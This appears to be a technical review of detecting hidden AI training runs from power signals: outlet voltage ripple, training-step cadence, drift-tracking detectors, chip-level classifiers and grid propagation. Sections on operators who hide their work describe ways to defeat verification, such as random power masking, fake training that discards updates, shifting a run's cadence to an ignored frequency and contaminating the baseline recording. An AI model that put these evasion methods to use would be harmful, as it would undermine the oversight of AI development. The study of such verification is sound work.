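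Calibration is the bigger problem for a verifier. The software has to fit two constants per server, or 20 for the ten servers, to the meter readings of the cluster's total power. This works best when the servers' loads change at different times, because the software can then tell which server caused a change in the total. Servers in a training run mostly speed up and slow down together, which would make their constants harder to separate. A verifier with the meter readings would also already know the cluster's total power, which matters more for checking a training run than the power of any one server. The method is mainly useful to a data-centre manager who knows the total and wants to know each server's power.

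Sen Gupta and colleagues suggest a way to handle servers whose ripple frequencies overlap completely. If one server's signal is hidden under another's, the software could estimate its power from visible servers that run the same application, since their power should rise and fall together. A manager who knows what the servers are running can reasonably assume this, but checking whether the hidden server is doing the same work as the others is part of a verifier's job.

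Two smaller tests examined the effect of the receiver's location. In the first, the researchers used extension cables to put between 6 and 50 feet of wire between a server and the recorder. The ripple weakened with distance for both makes of server, but the estimates became less accurate for the Dell and more accurate for the Lenovo, which the researchers could not explain. In the second, they split the six Dell servers between two phases of the laboratory's supply and measured each phase separately, because a receiver on one phase does not pick up the servers on another. In a data centre that uses all three phases, a receiver at a single outlet would therefore pick up only some of the servers. That might be enough to detect a run in which all the servers work in step, but not to measure its total power.

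### Recognising a program

A curve of power over time can also help identify the program that produced it. In *OutletSpy*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) tested this on a desktop computer with a 500-watt power supply. Their recorder was an ordinary computer sound card, connected through a small circuit that lowered the voltage.

The researchers first ran a simple test in which a computer's processor repeatedly worked for two seconds and then idled for two seconds. Large training runs repeat at a similar rate, and this test resembles AI training more closely than anything else in these studies. At an outlet in the next room, the ripple near 66 kilohertz followed the same four-second cycle, becoming stronger and dropping slightly in frequency whenever the processor was busy. The repetition was visible in the spectrum, so the receiver didn't need a coded message to detect it. However, the test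 used only one computer, and the researchers knew what rhythm to expect.

In the main experiment, the researchers opened and closed 16 common applications, including Word, Skype and Chrome, and recorded the ripple for four seconds after each launch. They trained a neural network on 150 launches of each application and tested it on 50 launches recorded on another day. It identified the right application 98.25% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Music or a web page running in the background reduced accuracy only slightly.

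The receiver in that test was on the same wiring branch as the computer. Zhang and colleagues also tried three outlets on other branches, in rooms whose plan shows distances from 3 to 8.8 metres. Accuracy was lower at all three and fell further when the outlet was on a different phase. The researchers explain that an outlet on the same branch shares more wire with the computer, so more of the ripple reaches it.

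The network recognised the burst of processor activity when an application opens, rather than what the application did afterwards. A training run also has a start, but it lasts for weeks, and a verifier who begins measuring in the middle would need to recognise steady processor activity, which the experiment did not test.

The network also needed about 50 example launches of each application, which took around two hours to collect on a computer with the same processor and power supply as the target. For AI training, the equivalent would be running similar software on similar servers, which is expensive but possible for a government. Keeping the examples up to date would be harder. When the researchers tested other versions of four applications, the network recognised every version of two of them, a video player and a PDF reader. But it failed on every launch of some newer versions of CCleaner,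 a clean-up tool, and it recognised older versions of the file-compression program WinRAR only 10 to 35% of the time. Adding examples from one more version of each application raised accuracy to at least 80% for every version.

AI developers change their training software often, so a verifier's example patterns could go out of date even if no one tried to deceive the verifier. The verifier would then have to decide whether an unfamiliar pattern came from a forbidden training run or a software update.

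Zhang and colleagues tested whether their system could detect applications it had not learned. They left out four of the 16 applications at a time, and a second classifier separated familiar launches from unfamiliar ones almost perfectly. But they had trained this classifier on other launches of the same four applications, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to a completely new program.

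In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) had a purpose much closer to verification. They wanted supercomputer administrators to be able to check that users were running the programs they had declared. They mention a 2014 case in which researchers were caught mining digital currency on a publicly funded supercomputer. Job records often don't help with this check, because they may give only a meaningless file name.

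Researchers measured the current drawn by one rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. All of the rack's current passed through their sensor, which sat in the supply line and recorded the effective current 120 times a second. They ran 12 programs that imitate common scientific calculations, such as simulating fluids or sorting numbers, 50 times each. They then trained a random forest, a large set of simple decision rules that vote on the answer, to recognise the programs from the recordings.

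For some programs, the method achieved a precision of up to 97% and a recall of 95%, even when other programs were running on the rack. Precision is the share of its detections that were correct, and recall is the share of actual runs that it detected. Results for other programs were weaker when the rack was running a lot of other work.

This suggests that the combined power of dozens of machines can be enough to identify a program, even without separating out each machine's share. That is encouraging for a verifier, who would also measure many servers together. But the sensor measured current directly. Voltage measured at another outlet would be as useful only if it followed the rack's current just as closely and quickly, and the voltage experiments on servers produced at most one estimate per second. The comparison therefore supports metering the facility's supply line more than measuring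 at an outlet.

The test was also easier than real verification in some ways. Each program ran on the same input every time. Copos and Peisert note that compiling a program with different settings could change its power pattern enough to cause mistakes. They did not consider users who deliberately disguise their work.

### Larger sites, AI chips and operators who hide their work

Parshall reports finding no measurement of a server power supply in the range from 2 to 150 kilohertz, but the experiments described here include several. The 13 servers that Islam and Ren tested produced ripple at about 63 to 70 kilohertz, the PowerEdge server that Shao and colleagues tested produced it at 65.8 kilohertz, and the ten servers in the 2023 study produced it in much the same range. This is good evidence that ordinary servers produce detectable ripple at these frequencies. But none of those servers had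 a power supply rated above 750 watts, and none was doing AI work on graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that most large training runs use. Measurements may therefore still be missing for the servers used in large training runs.

All of these studies varied the load on ordinary processors. Shao and colleagues expected a GPU to change a computer's current in much the same way, with good reason, since a power supply responds to the total power it delivers, regardless of which chip uses it. It is uncertain how larger power supplies would respond. They may use paired circuits that partly cancel each other's ripple, and even the small supplies in these experiments responded to load in different ways. Measuring one AI server during training, with a recorder on a nearby outlet, would answer much of this question.

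The effect of scale is harder to test. Islam and Ren's whole prototype was limited to 1,250 watts, about enough for one H100 chip and its share of the server. Parshall's 32-megawatt training run would draw about 25,000 times as much. At that size, thousands of power supplies behind many separate transformers would produce ripple at overlapping frequencies.

Islam and Ren simulated a larger data centre, with 650 servers in each of three groups, because an attack on a real one might have damaged it. They made 50 copies of the recordings from their 13 servers, changed the power and frequency of each copy randomly by 10%, and calculated the resulting voltage. The attacker's timing was only slightly less accurate than in the small system. However, the attacker had servers in all three groups and could measure the voltage at each. The calculation also assumed that the wiring would carry the ripple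 as the formulas predict, which is one of the main things a real experiment would need to check.

None of the experiments involved an uncooperative data centre. In the shared-rack test, the tenants did not know that anyone was measuring them, but they did not try to hide their work. The only direct evidence on hiding comes from two defences that Shao and colleagues tried on a single computer.

One defence ran extra calculations at random times. To make more than 30% of the received bits wrong, it had to add over 20 watts to the power draw of a computer that idled at 28 watts. This kind of interference might not hide a training run for long, because a verifier could recover the original pattern by averaging over many steps.

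The other defence set a new random target for the computer's total power, between 35 and 85 watts, every 40 milliseconds, then slowed the processor down or gave it extra work to match. The receiver could no longer find even the six known bits at the start of a block. Averaging would help much less here, because the random targets largely replace the original pattern instead of being added to it. How much the defence slowed the computer depended on the work. Training a small model took longer when the average target was low, because the defence often had to slow the processor down. An operator hiding a large run this way would have to accept a similar delay or pay for the extra power across thousands of servers.

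## What does AI training look like in electrical power, and can it be told from other work?

In most of the experiments inside buildings, researchers deliberately made the load rise and fall. A large training run produces a similar pattern on its own, because its chips have to wait for one another at every step.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run the model on a batch of data. In the backward pass, they calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. The chips then exchange their results and change the weights (the optimiser update). They draw more power during the two passes, when their arithmetic units are busy, than during the exchange and the update, when the chips mainly move data.

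No chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished, so the chips' power rises and falls together. In logs from 16 H100 chips working on one model, Parshall found that the swing in their total power was 96 to 97% of the sum of the individual chips' swings. This matters more in larger runs, because synchronized swings grow in proportion to the number of chips, while independent ones grow only with its square root. If 10,000 chips each swing by 200 watts, their total would swing by 2 megawatts if they moved in step, but by only about 20 kilowatts if they varied independently.

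A chip working alone doesn't have to wait for others, so its power draw can stay nearly steady. Kimpson and colleagues measured a cadence on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, but it changed the chip's draw of about 370 watts by only about 0.4%. Inefficient software can still make a single chip's power swing widely. Alexakis and colleagues found that a workstation card's power hardly moved during a well-optimised training job but alternated between two levels, in a nearly rectangular wave, during an unoptimised one. Because the swing comes from waiting, any job that makes many chips wait at the same moments can produce one, whether or not it trains a model.

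### How fast the power swings, and how far

Companies that run the largest facilities rarely publish their power readings, so researchers often model the power a large run should draw. Ko and Zhu (2025) built such a model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study how data centres might disturb the grid, and chose its values from published measurements. In their model, a training step repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The chips compute at high power for 55 to 80% of each step, then their power falls by about 30% for the rest. The length of a step varies randomly by about 10%.

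Ko and Zhu also model fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Its steps repeat 0.3 to 0.7 times a second, and power falls by about 80% between bursts of computing. They expect this pattern only early in a fine-tuning job, followed by steady high power. They attribute the shift to a lower learning rate, which makes each update to the weights smaller. This explanation is unconvincing because a small update takes as much arithmetic as a large one.

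The evidence is better for the shape of these patterns than for their timing. Ko and Zhu found a good resemblance between their simulated power and public recordings, and researchers at Amazon's cloud business and Meta told them that the simulation matched their experience. But the main frequencies in the recordings differed from those in the simulation, which Ko and Zhu put down to different chips and AI model sizes. The figure of about 1 Hz rests partly on grid monitoring reports that linked AI data centres to oscillations near that frequency.

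The best public measurements come from smaller jobs. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports the power drawn by four-chip H100 servers at a US national laboratory in Colorado. One job fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, on 2 to 16 servers. After about three minutes of loading, the power began to swing as the chips alternated between computing and moving data. Both the average power and its variability grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the servers work in step.

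Parshall analysed the logs from the four-server version of this job. Each step took 10.1 to 10.3 seconds, with the chips drawing about 11 kilowatts for a little over half of that time and about 8.6 kilowatts for the rest. The swing was 2.32 to 2.45 kilowatts, or 21 to 22% of the chips' power. Parshall estimated that it would be only about 9% of the whole site's power, because the power used by cooling and other equipment does not rise and fall with the steps. He also used recordings of jobs on single eight-chip servers, published by Elsayed and colleagues. The slowest steps in his collection took 16 seconds.

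The ten-second step may be partly due to how the laboratory ran the job. To save memory on the chips, the software kept part of the model's data in the servers' ordinary memory and moved it back and forth at each step, which takes time. A company with more chips could avoid these transfers. The logs would have missed any faster pattern, because each software reading is an average over the previous second.

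| Job | Chips | Length of a step | Fall in power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Hundreds or thousands | 0.7 to 2 seconds | About 30% | Model |
| Fine-tuning | Fewer | 1.4 to 3.3 seconds | About 80% | Model |
| Fine-tuning Llama-2 70B | 16 | 10.1 to 10.3 seconds | 21 to 22% | Measured |

A rough calculation shows why even large runs may not stay near 1 Hz. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose that 20,000 H100s train a model with 400 billion weights on batches of 16 million tokens. At the speed that Parshall assumes for the H100, and with the chips achieving 40% of it, the computing part of one step takes

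6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10⁷) ÷ (20,000 × 0.4 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.4 seconds.

The cadence is then at most 0.4 Hz, and doubling the batch would lower it to about 0.2 Hz. A verifier must therefore either know the model size, batch size and number of chips, or search a wide range of frequencies.

Training also causes slower changes in power when developers pause it to test the model, which they do regularly. The Llama job paused every 48 steps, or about every eight minutes at the pace in Parshall's logs. Vercellino and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and tested it by generating pictures. On 16 servers, the power moved between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, mostly during these tests. A verifier who knew a declared run's testing schedule could look for these changes as well as the cadence.

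### Why inference usually has no steady beat

A model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt in a short burst of heavy computing. In the second, called decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each decoding step takes a fairly regular time, but the server adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step. The amount of work therefore keeps changing, and the power varies, but not at any one frequency.

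Vercellino and colleagues measured the power of a server running Llama-3 70B while sending it requests at a steady rate for three minutes at a time. Average power rose with the request rate and levelled off at about 2.8 kilowatts at 25 requests a second. There were also occasional sudden drops. One server's power during inference is therefore not especially smooth, but a data centre has many servers, and their variations mostly cancel if users send requests independently. If one server's power varies by 300 watts around 2.8 kilowatts, or 11%, the total for 100 such servers would vary by about 3 kilowatts around 280 kilowatts, or 1%.

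Some inference does repeat regularly. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of servers that only run prefill under constant heavy demand, since each batch of prompts requires similar work. Another is offline inference, such as running a model on thousands of test questions, where nobody is waiting for an answer and the software can process equal batches one after another. A program that automatically sends requests at fixed intervals would also produce a regular pattern.

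The hardware can also produce regular patterns. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a spectral line at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that came from the chip's own power management. It appeared whenever the load varied, regardless of what the chip was computing. They expect it to matter less in a large facility, because each chip's controller works independently, while training synchronizes the chips.

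How much a facility's power swings depends on how its training jobs divide the power and how similar their cadences are. Alexakis and colleagues modelled three facilities with the same average demand. When one training job took all the power available for AI work, the facility's power swung by 58% of its average. When many jobs with different cadences shared that power, it swung by 12%. When three jobs with similar cadences together used 40% of the facility's power, it swung by 29%, because the jobs drifted in and out of step every few seconds. In a short recording, a verifier could mistake such a facility for one with a single larger run. A recording of a few minutes would show the three cadences as separate lines in the spectrum if each stayed steady.

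### Following a cadence that drifts

The cadence of a real training run varies. One overheating chip or congested network link can slow every chip in the run for tens of seconds to hours. This shifts the run's spectral line, so a detector that looks for a narrow peak at one frequency loses it. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that follows the line as it moves, and tested it on simulated readings from a facility meter.

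They simulated training with Ko and Zhu's model, to which they added the drift. The length of step i is

T_i = 1 ÷ [f₀ × g_i × (1 + ξ_i)]

where

- f₀ is the run's usual cadence, between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz
- ξ_i is a random variation of about 10% that changes at every step
- g_i is a factor that wanders slowly around 1.

The main training run took 90% of the AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. A comparison simulation used the same facility but replaced the main run with inference. No published model of inference power was available, so the simulation used one made for the study, with a constant load, random variation at frequencies spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz, and short extra pulses when prompts arrive.

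The detector cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates the spectrum of each. It searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, which it divides into 23 narrow bands, or bins, 0.0625 Hz apart. In each frame, it compares the strength of every bin with the frame's median and takes the logarithm of the ratio. A value of 0 means that the bin is typical, and 2.5 means that it is about 12 times as strong as the median. The detector then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score,

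V = [sum of the values along the path − number of bins moved] ÷ number of frames.

The subtraction lowers a path's score each time it jumps between frequencies. A slowly drifting line is strong enough to outweigh an occasional deduction, but random peaks usually lie too far apart to join into a path. The detector finds the best path with the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps only the best route to each bin at each frame, so it doesn't have to check every possible path separately.

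An invented example with three frames and three bins shows how this works.

| Recording | Frame | 0.875 Hz | 0.9375 Hz | 1.0 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Training | 2 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Training | 3 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Inference | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Inference | 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Inference | 3 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

In the training recording, the line moves up by one bin after the first frame. A path that follows it scores (2.5 + 2.6 + 2.4 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.17, including a penalty of 1 for the move, while a path that stays at 0.9375 Hz scores only 1.83. In the inference recording, a path that takes the strongest bin in every frame moves two bins up and two bins back, so it scores (1.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 4) ÷ 3 = −0.3. The best path stays at 0.875 Hz and scores 0.57.

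The detector finds a best path even in pure noise, so it needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91 so that about 1% of simulated recordings without a main training run would exceed it. One inference recording they show scored 0.73, so it did not raise an alarm.

When the operator made no attempt to hide, the detector found every run whose cadence typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% of runs with 0.8 Hz of drift, and 96% with 1.5 Hz. A simpler test that looked for the highest peak in the spectrum found 98% of runs when the cadence did not drift, but only 59% with 0.1 Hz of drift and 23% with 0.4 Hz. In the simulation, following the spectral line as it drifts largely solves the serious problem that drift causes for simple methods.

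### What the meter has to record

Kimpson and colleagues then made the simulated meter worse until detection failed. Detection worked well when the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. It fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% when each reading averaged over one second, even with 20 readings a second.

Averaging over τ seconds reduces a swing at frequency f to a fraction

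|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

of its original size. For a 1 Hz cadence, a half-second average leaves 64% of the swing and a one-second average leaves none.

The limit is two readings a second, although cadences of up to 1.5 Hz would normally need more than three. Two are enough because a cadence too fast for that rate appears at a false, lower frequency that is still inside the search range. For example, 1.4 Hz appears as 0.6 Hz. Many real meters filter out fast changes to prevent this effect, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

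Detection also requires the cadence to pass through the equipment between the chips and the meter. In the simulation, removing at least 90% of the variation around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz cut detection to between 45% and 63%. Power smoothing could remove even more of this variation.

A basic sensor is enough for all of this. A recorder at an outlet can calculate the RMS voltage of every grid cycle, which gives 50 or 60 readings a second.

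### How much the simulation can tell a verifier

The 96% figure measures how well the detector follows a drifting line in noise. The simulation assumes that training produces such a line and inference doesn't, so the figure doesn't measure how often this holds for real workloads. Measurements give some support to the assumption about training, but Kimpson and colleagues did not check their inference model against any recordings. The false-alarm rate depends on that model. It is also a rough estimate, because they set each threshold using 200 simulated recordings and allowed two of them to exceed it.

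They also simulated five loads that were not real training, including a repeating calculation unrelated to AI, a power-management cycle and inference with requests arriving in a regular rhythm. They tested three methods of distinguishing these loads from training, two of which used the detector's score along with other features of the power. All three methods classed at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to a facility whose other work has no regular rhythm.

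One of the five loads ran complete training steps but discarded each update instead of changing the weights. It drew exactly the same power as training, so no analysis of the power could tell the two apart. An operator could use such a load to support a false declaration.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each facility's known spectral lines, as physicists do for interference in gravitational-wave detectors. A verifier would need access to the facility to compile the list, and an operator who knew what was on it could move the cadence of a hidden run to a frequency that the verifier ignores.

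The detector's search range is another limitation, because it starts at 0.3 Hz and the steps in Parshall's logs repeat at about 0.1 Hz. Their nearly square pulses also produce weaker lines at multiples of 0.1 Hz, some of which fall inside the range, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test runs this slow. Extending the range requires longer recordings. A 16-second frame contains 16 steps at 1 Hz but fewer than two at 0.1 Hz. Capturing 16 of the slower steps would take a 160-second frame, and 36 overlapping frames would take about 49 minutes. That is short compared with a run that lasts months, so slow steps are manageable if the verifier knows to look for them.

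The simulated meter also measures the facility's power, not the voltage at an outlet outside. The detector could process a voltage recording in the same way, since its only input is a series of readings, and Parshall has looked for logged training pulses in real grid recordings. But a verifier would have to set the threshold using recordings made at the same outlet when no training was under way, and might not know when that was without access to the facility.

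### Sensors closer to the chip

Measuring at the chip gives much more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables that power a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI, including idling. A random forest, the type of classifier Copos and Peisert used on their rack of computers, sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

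The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, which inference does not have. Power dips during the update because the chip spends most of that time moving data in memory. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled about 10 million times a second, but a much slower recorder would have been enough, since accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one reading in 256. Almost all of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and the phases of a training step differed most below 200 Hz.

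The inference recordings all covered prefill-style processing, in batches of the same size as those used for training. This made the test harder in one way, because decoding should look less like training than prefill does. But the 97% figure does not cover generating answers, which is a large part of what a commercial service does.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own counters instead of a probe. They read nine counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. It also worked on chip models it had not been trained on. It detected only 43 to 87% of the hardest disguised training, which was also absent from its training data.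 The method also needs special hardware to stop the operator from falsifying the counters.

If the 3.06% false-alarm rate applied separately to each of 20,000 chips doing inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about 600 of them as training at any moment. Rahman and Tajdari found that training spread over several chips was easier to detect than training on one, so a verifier could reduce false alarms by requiring many chips to show signs of training at the same time.

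Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator cannot fully hide the energy that training needs. Training includes a backward pass, so it takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model forward once, and so about three times the energy. But someone who measures only power doesn't know how many tokens the chips are processing. A facility that serves three times as many tokens could use the same energy without training anything.

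The accuracy figures for these classifiers and the 96% for the simulated facility meter are not directly comparable. Kimpson and colleagues tested whole simulated facilities at a chosen false-alarm rate, while the two chip-level studies classified real recordings from individual chips, or from several in one server. The chip-level results are better evidence that training differs from other work, but weaker evidence for measurement from outside, because the signals they rely on may not reach the grid. Memory use affects the voltage only through its effect on power. A power supply that takes 20 to 30 milliseconds to respond, like the one in the Dell server that Shao and colleagues tested, would remove most of a 200 Hz variation, which repeats every 5 milliseconds.

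A verifier might also learn what the declared work looks like and flag anything else, without having to recognise training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tested this on one H200 with a small language model. He recorded the chip's current during prefill, decoding and idling, then trained a detector on those recordings alone. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, usually within about three seconds of training starting, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

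The method fails if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods he used to set the threshold, the detector missed one type of hidden training completely, with no increase in false alarms to reveal the problem. A verifier measuring at an outlet outside the facility would be especially vulnerable, because they would have to rely on the operator's account of what the chips were doing during the recording.

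## How much of the signal gets out of the building?

A signal from the servers has to travel backwards through the equipment that powers them to reach an outlet outside the data centre. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data-centre power systems, describes the usual chain. A transformer lowers the voltage of the utility's medium-voltage line to a few hundred volts. A UPS provides backup, distribution units divide the power among the racks, and each server's own power supply produces the direct current that the chips need. Outside the building, the signal has to pass along the line to the substation, then through another feeder and another transformer. Slow changes in power are weakened far less along this path than fast ripple is.

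### What the facility's equipment passes on

Large data centres often use a double-conversion UPS, which turns the incoming alternating current into direct current and then makes new alternating current for the servers. The servers' ripple stops at the output side of this UPS, except for whatever leaks across. The grid side also has ripple, but the UPS's own switches produce it. Shao and colleagues tested a small UPS that let the servers' ripple through, but it was a simpler type.

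A verifier could try to follow the ripple of the UPS instead. According to *From Grid to Chip*, the transistors in such input stages switch at tens of kilohertz. A facility has far fewer UPS units than servers, so the spectral lines from the UPS units would overlap less. If this ripple grows with load, as it does in many smaller power supplies, it would reflect the total power drawn by everything behind the UPS. The experiments inside buildings did not include a UPS of this kind, so whether this would work is a guess.

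Slow changes get through because the capacitors in these converters store only enough energy for a fraction of a second. When the servers draw more power, the energy in a capacitor falls, and a controller draws more from upstream to restore it. Alexakis and colleagues model this with one formula for the servers' power supplies and a similar one for the UPS. For the power supplies, the ratio of outgoing to incoming variation is

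H = (k_p s + k_i) ÷ (s² + k_p s + k_i)

where

- s is 2πf times the imaginary unit, and f is the frequency at which the load varies
- k_p sets how strongly the controller reacts to missing energy
- k_i sets how strongly it reacts when the energy stays missing.

The UPS formula has smaller values of k_p and k_i, so the UPS reacts more slowly, and an extra term for the time its current takes to respond. Multiplying the two ratios gives the share of the load's variation that reaches the grid. The values that Alexakis and colleagues took from industrial practice give these results:

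| Frequency of the load's variation | Share that reaches the grid |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 101% |
| 10 Hz | 124% |
| 100 Hz | 10% |
| 1,000 Hz | 0.07% |

Power variation from training steps that repeat about once a second leaves the building almost unchanged. Variation at 10 Hz is amplified because the controllers overshoot. These results come from a model and do not apply to a facility that adds storage to smooth its power.

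*From Grid to Chip* describes a shift towards distributing direct current at about 800 volts, converted from alternating current either in a unit beside the racks or in one stage for the whole facility. A few large converters then produce the ripple instead of the servers. Slow changes in load would still reach the grid through those converters.

### How far the fast ripple travels

Shao and colleagues expected their method to work over a few tens of metres, the typical range of power-line adapters, which send internet data over household wiring. They based this on a commercial adapter whose signal was about as strong at the outlet as a computer's ripple. They also noted that the filters between buildings keep adapters from communicating reliably from one building to another.

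The comparison is rough because the adapter works at megahertz frequencies, which wires usually weaken more than they weaken ripple at 67 kilohertz, so the ripple could travel further than the adapter's signal. Some smart meters send readings over low-voltage lines as far as the neighbourhood transformer, at frequencies that overlap with the ripple's. *Measurement and Characterization of the Stationary Noise in Narrowband Power Line Communication* (2019) compares the noise in such systems at customers' meters and at the transformer. It reports more narrow peaks at the transformer and attributes the difference to the combined noise from all the homes on the same branch. High-frequency noise from household devices therefore seems to travel at least as far as the transformer, although by then it is mixed with noise from other homes.

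Engineers call disturbances between 2 and 150 kilohertz supraharmonics (Rönnberg and Bollen, 2017, *Propagation of Supraharmonics in the Low Voltage Grid*). PFC ripple is one example. According to Dewesoft, a maker of measuring instruments, such currents tend to circulate among nearby devices instead of returning to the transformer. This happens because a coil's impedance rises with frequency, while a capacitor's falls.

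Suppose a 1-megavolt-ampere transformer supplies a building at 480 volts and has an impedance of 5%, a typical value. This is about 0.012 ohm at 60 Hz and would rise to about 13 ohms at 67 kilohertz if the transformer behaved as a simple coil. A 10-microfarad capacitor in a neighbouring machine's filter has an impedance of 0.24 ohm at that frequency. About 98% of the ripple current would therefore flow into the capacitor and 2% into the transformer.

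Real networks follow this simple picture only loosely. Fast signals can also cross a transformer through the stray capacitance between its windings. Coils and capacitors can resonate, so a small current produces a large voltage at certain frequencies. The transformer and capacitor in the example would resonate at about 9 kilohertz, and *From Grid to Chip* mentions resonances of 5 to 10 kilohertz at some data centres. Equipment that produces no ripple can still strengthen or weaken ripple from nearby equipment, depending on where it connects.

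Measurements confirm that the losses are hard to predict. *The Effects of Supraharmonic Distortion in MV and LV AC Grids*, a 2024 review, reports that the transfer from medium to low voltage varied by a factor of about 2 to 3. It also describes a case much closer to a verifier's situation, where a disturbance passed from one low-voltage network to another through two transformers and the medium-voltage grid between them. At several frequencies, the disturbance was 2 to 3 times as large at the far end, although one would normally expect it to shrink.

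This shows that a transformer doesn't always block signals in the ripple's range. A verifier may still be unable to rely on them, because a resonance helps only near its own frequency, which can shift when someone connects or disconnects equipment. There is also little data on ordinary losses. *Assessment of conducted disturbances above 2kHz in MV and LV power systems* (2020), by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, draws no conclusions about attenuation from its field measurements, because the engineers could not measure one inverter's current in two places at once.

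A receiver in a neighbouring building might pick up some ripple from a small server room without a double-conversion UPS if the wiring were favourable, but the experiments inside buildings did not test this. At a large AI data centre, the UPS and the many overlapping power supplies make the servers' ripple a poor signal to measure from outside the building.

### How far the slow change moves the voltage

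The slow change is easier to calculate. Seen from the facility's connection point, the grid behaves roughly like a steady voltage source behind a single impedance, which consists of a resistance R and a reactance X. The reactance comes mainly from the magnetic fields of lines and transformers. The load draws active power P, which does the work, and reactive power Q, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment without doing any.

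If V is the voltage at the facility and j is the imaginary unit, which marks a shift of a quarter of a cycle, the current is (P − jQ) ÷ V. Multiplying it by the impedance gives the voltage lost on the way:

(R + jX)(P − jQ) ÷ V = (RP + XQ) ÷ V + j(XP − RQ) ÷ V

The first term is in step with the voltage and makes it smaller. The second is a quarter-cycle out of step, so for a small drop it mainly shifts the timing of the wave, which engineers express as a phase angle. When the load changes by ΔP and ΔQ, the voltage and the angle change by

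ΔV ÷ V ≈ −(R ΔP + X ΔQ) ÷ V²

Δθ ≈ −(X ΔP − R ΔQ) ÷ V² (in radians).

Utilities usually describe the impedance by the short-circuit capacity, V² ÷ √(R² + X²), which is the power that would flow if someone connected the wires together at that point. A grid with a higher short-circuit capacity is stiffer, meaning that a load moves the voltage less.

Suppose that a facility's power swings by 30 megawatts while its reactive power stays constant. The short-circuit capacity is 5,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA), and X is 10 times R, as is common on high-voltage lines. R is then about a tenth of the whole impedance, and X is nearly all of it. The voltage changes by

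(30 ÷ 5,000) × 0.0995 ≈ 0.0006

or 0.06%, which is 0.07 volt at a 120-volt outlet. The angle changes by

(30 ÷ 5,000) × 0.995 ≈ 0.006 radian

or about 0.3 degrees. A facility drawing 100 megawatts would produce such a swing if its whole load fell by 30% in every training step, the figure that Ko and Zhu assume for large runs.

Reactive power complicates the voltage reading. On this grid, 1 megavolt-ampere reactive (MVAr) moves the voltage as much as 10 megawatts of active power. If the facility's reactive power rose by 3 MVAr with each swing, the change in voltage would double to 0.12%, and if it fell by 3 MVAr, the voltage would hardly move. Either change would alter the shift in angle by only about 1%, so the angle is a more reliable sign of active power.

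The formula also leaves out a smaller effect. *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) shows that a load already drawing a large current lowers the voltage slightly when it draws more, even without any resistance or reactive power. For a facility drawing 100 megawatts in this example, the paper's equation adds about 0.012%, a fifth of the main effect.

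These figures apply at the point where the facility connects to the grid. Transformers scale the voltage up or down without altering the percentage change much, so an outlet supplied from the same point would show nearly the same percentage change. An outlet supplied from elsewhere shares only part of the impedance. If it shares a fifth, the 30-megawatt swing changes its voltage by 0.014 volts and its angle by 0.07 degrees.

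The choice of phase matters less here than it does for ripple. A large facility usually spreads its load evenly over all three phases, so swings in its power draw move the three voltages together and the verifier can use an outlet on any of them.

### Choosing a sensor

Existing instruments can easily measure a change of 0.07 volt. Parshall estimated that a research-grade phasor measurement unit at a US national laboratory has voltage noise of 0.0009 to 0.0018% of its reading when averaged over 8 to 128 seconds. That is about 1 to 2 millivolts on a 120-volt supply, so the 0.07-volt change is more than 30 times as large. Voltage changes from other customers will usually matter much more than the instrument's noise.

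Measuring the angle takes more equipment. At 60 Hz, 0.34 degrees corresponds to 16 microseconds, so the sensor needs a clock accurate to a few microseconds, such as one synchronized to GPS satellites. It also needs a reference angle, because the grid's frequency always drifts a little, which shifts the angle at every outlet. A second sensor on the same grid but far from the facility would show the same drift, so subtracting its readings would leave mostly local changes.

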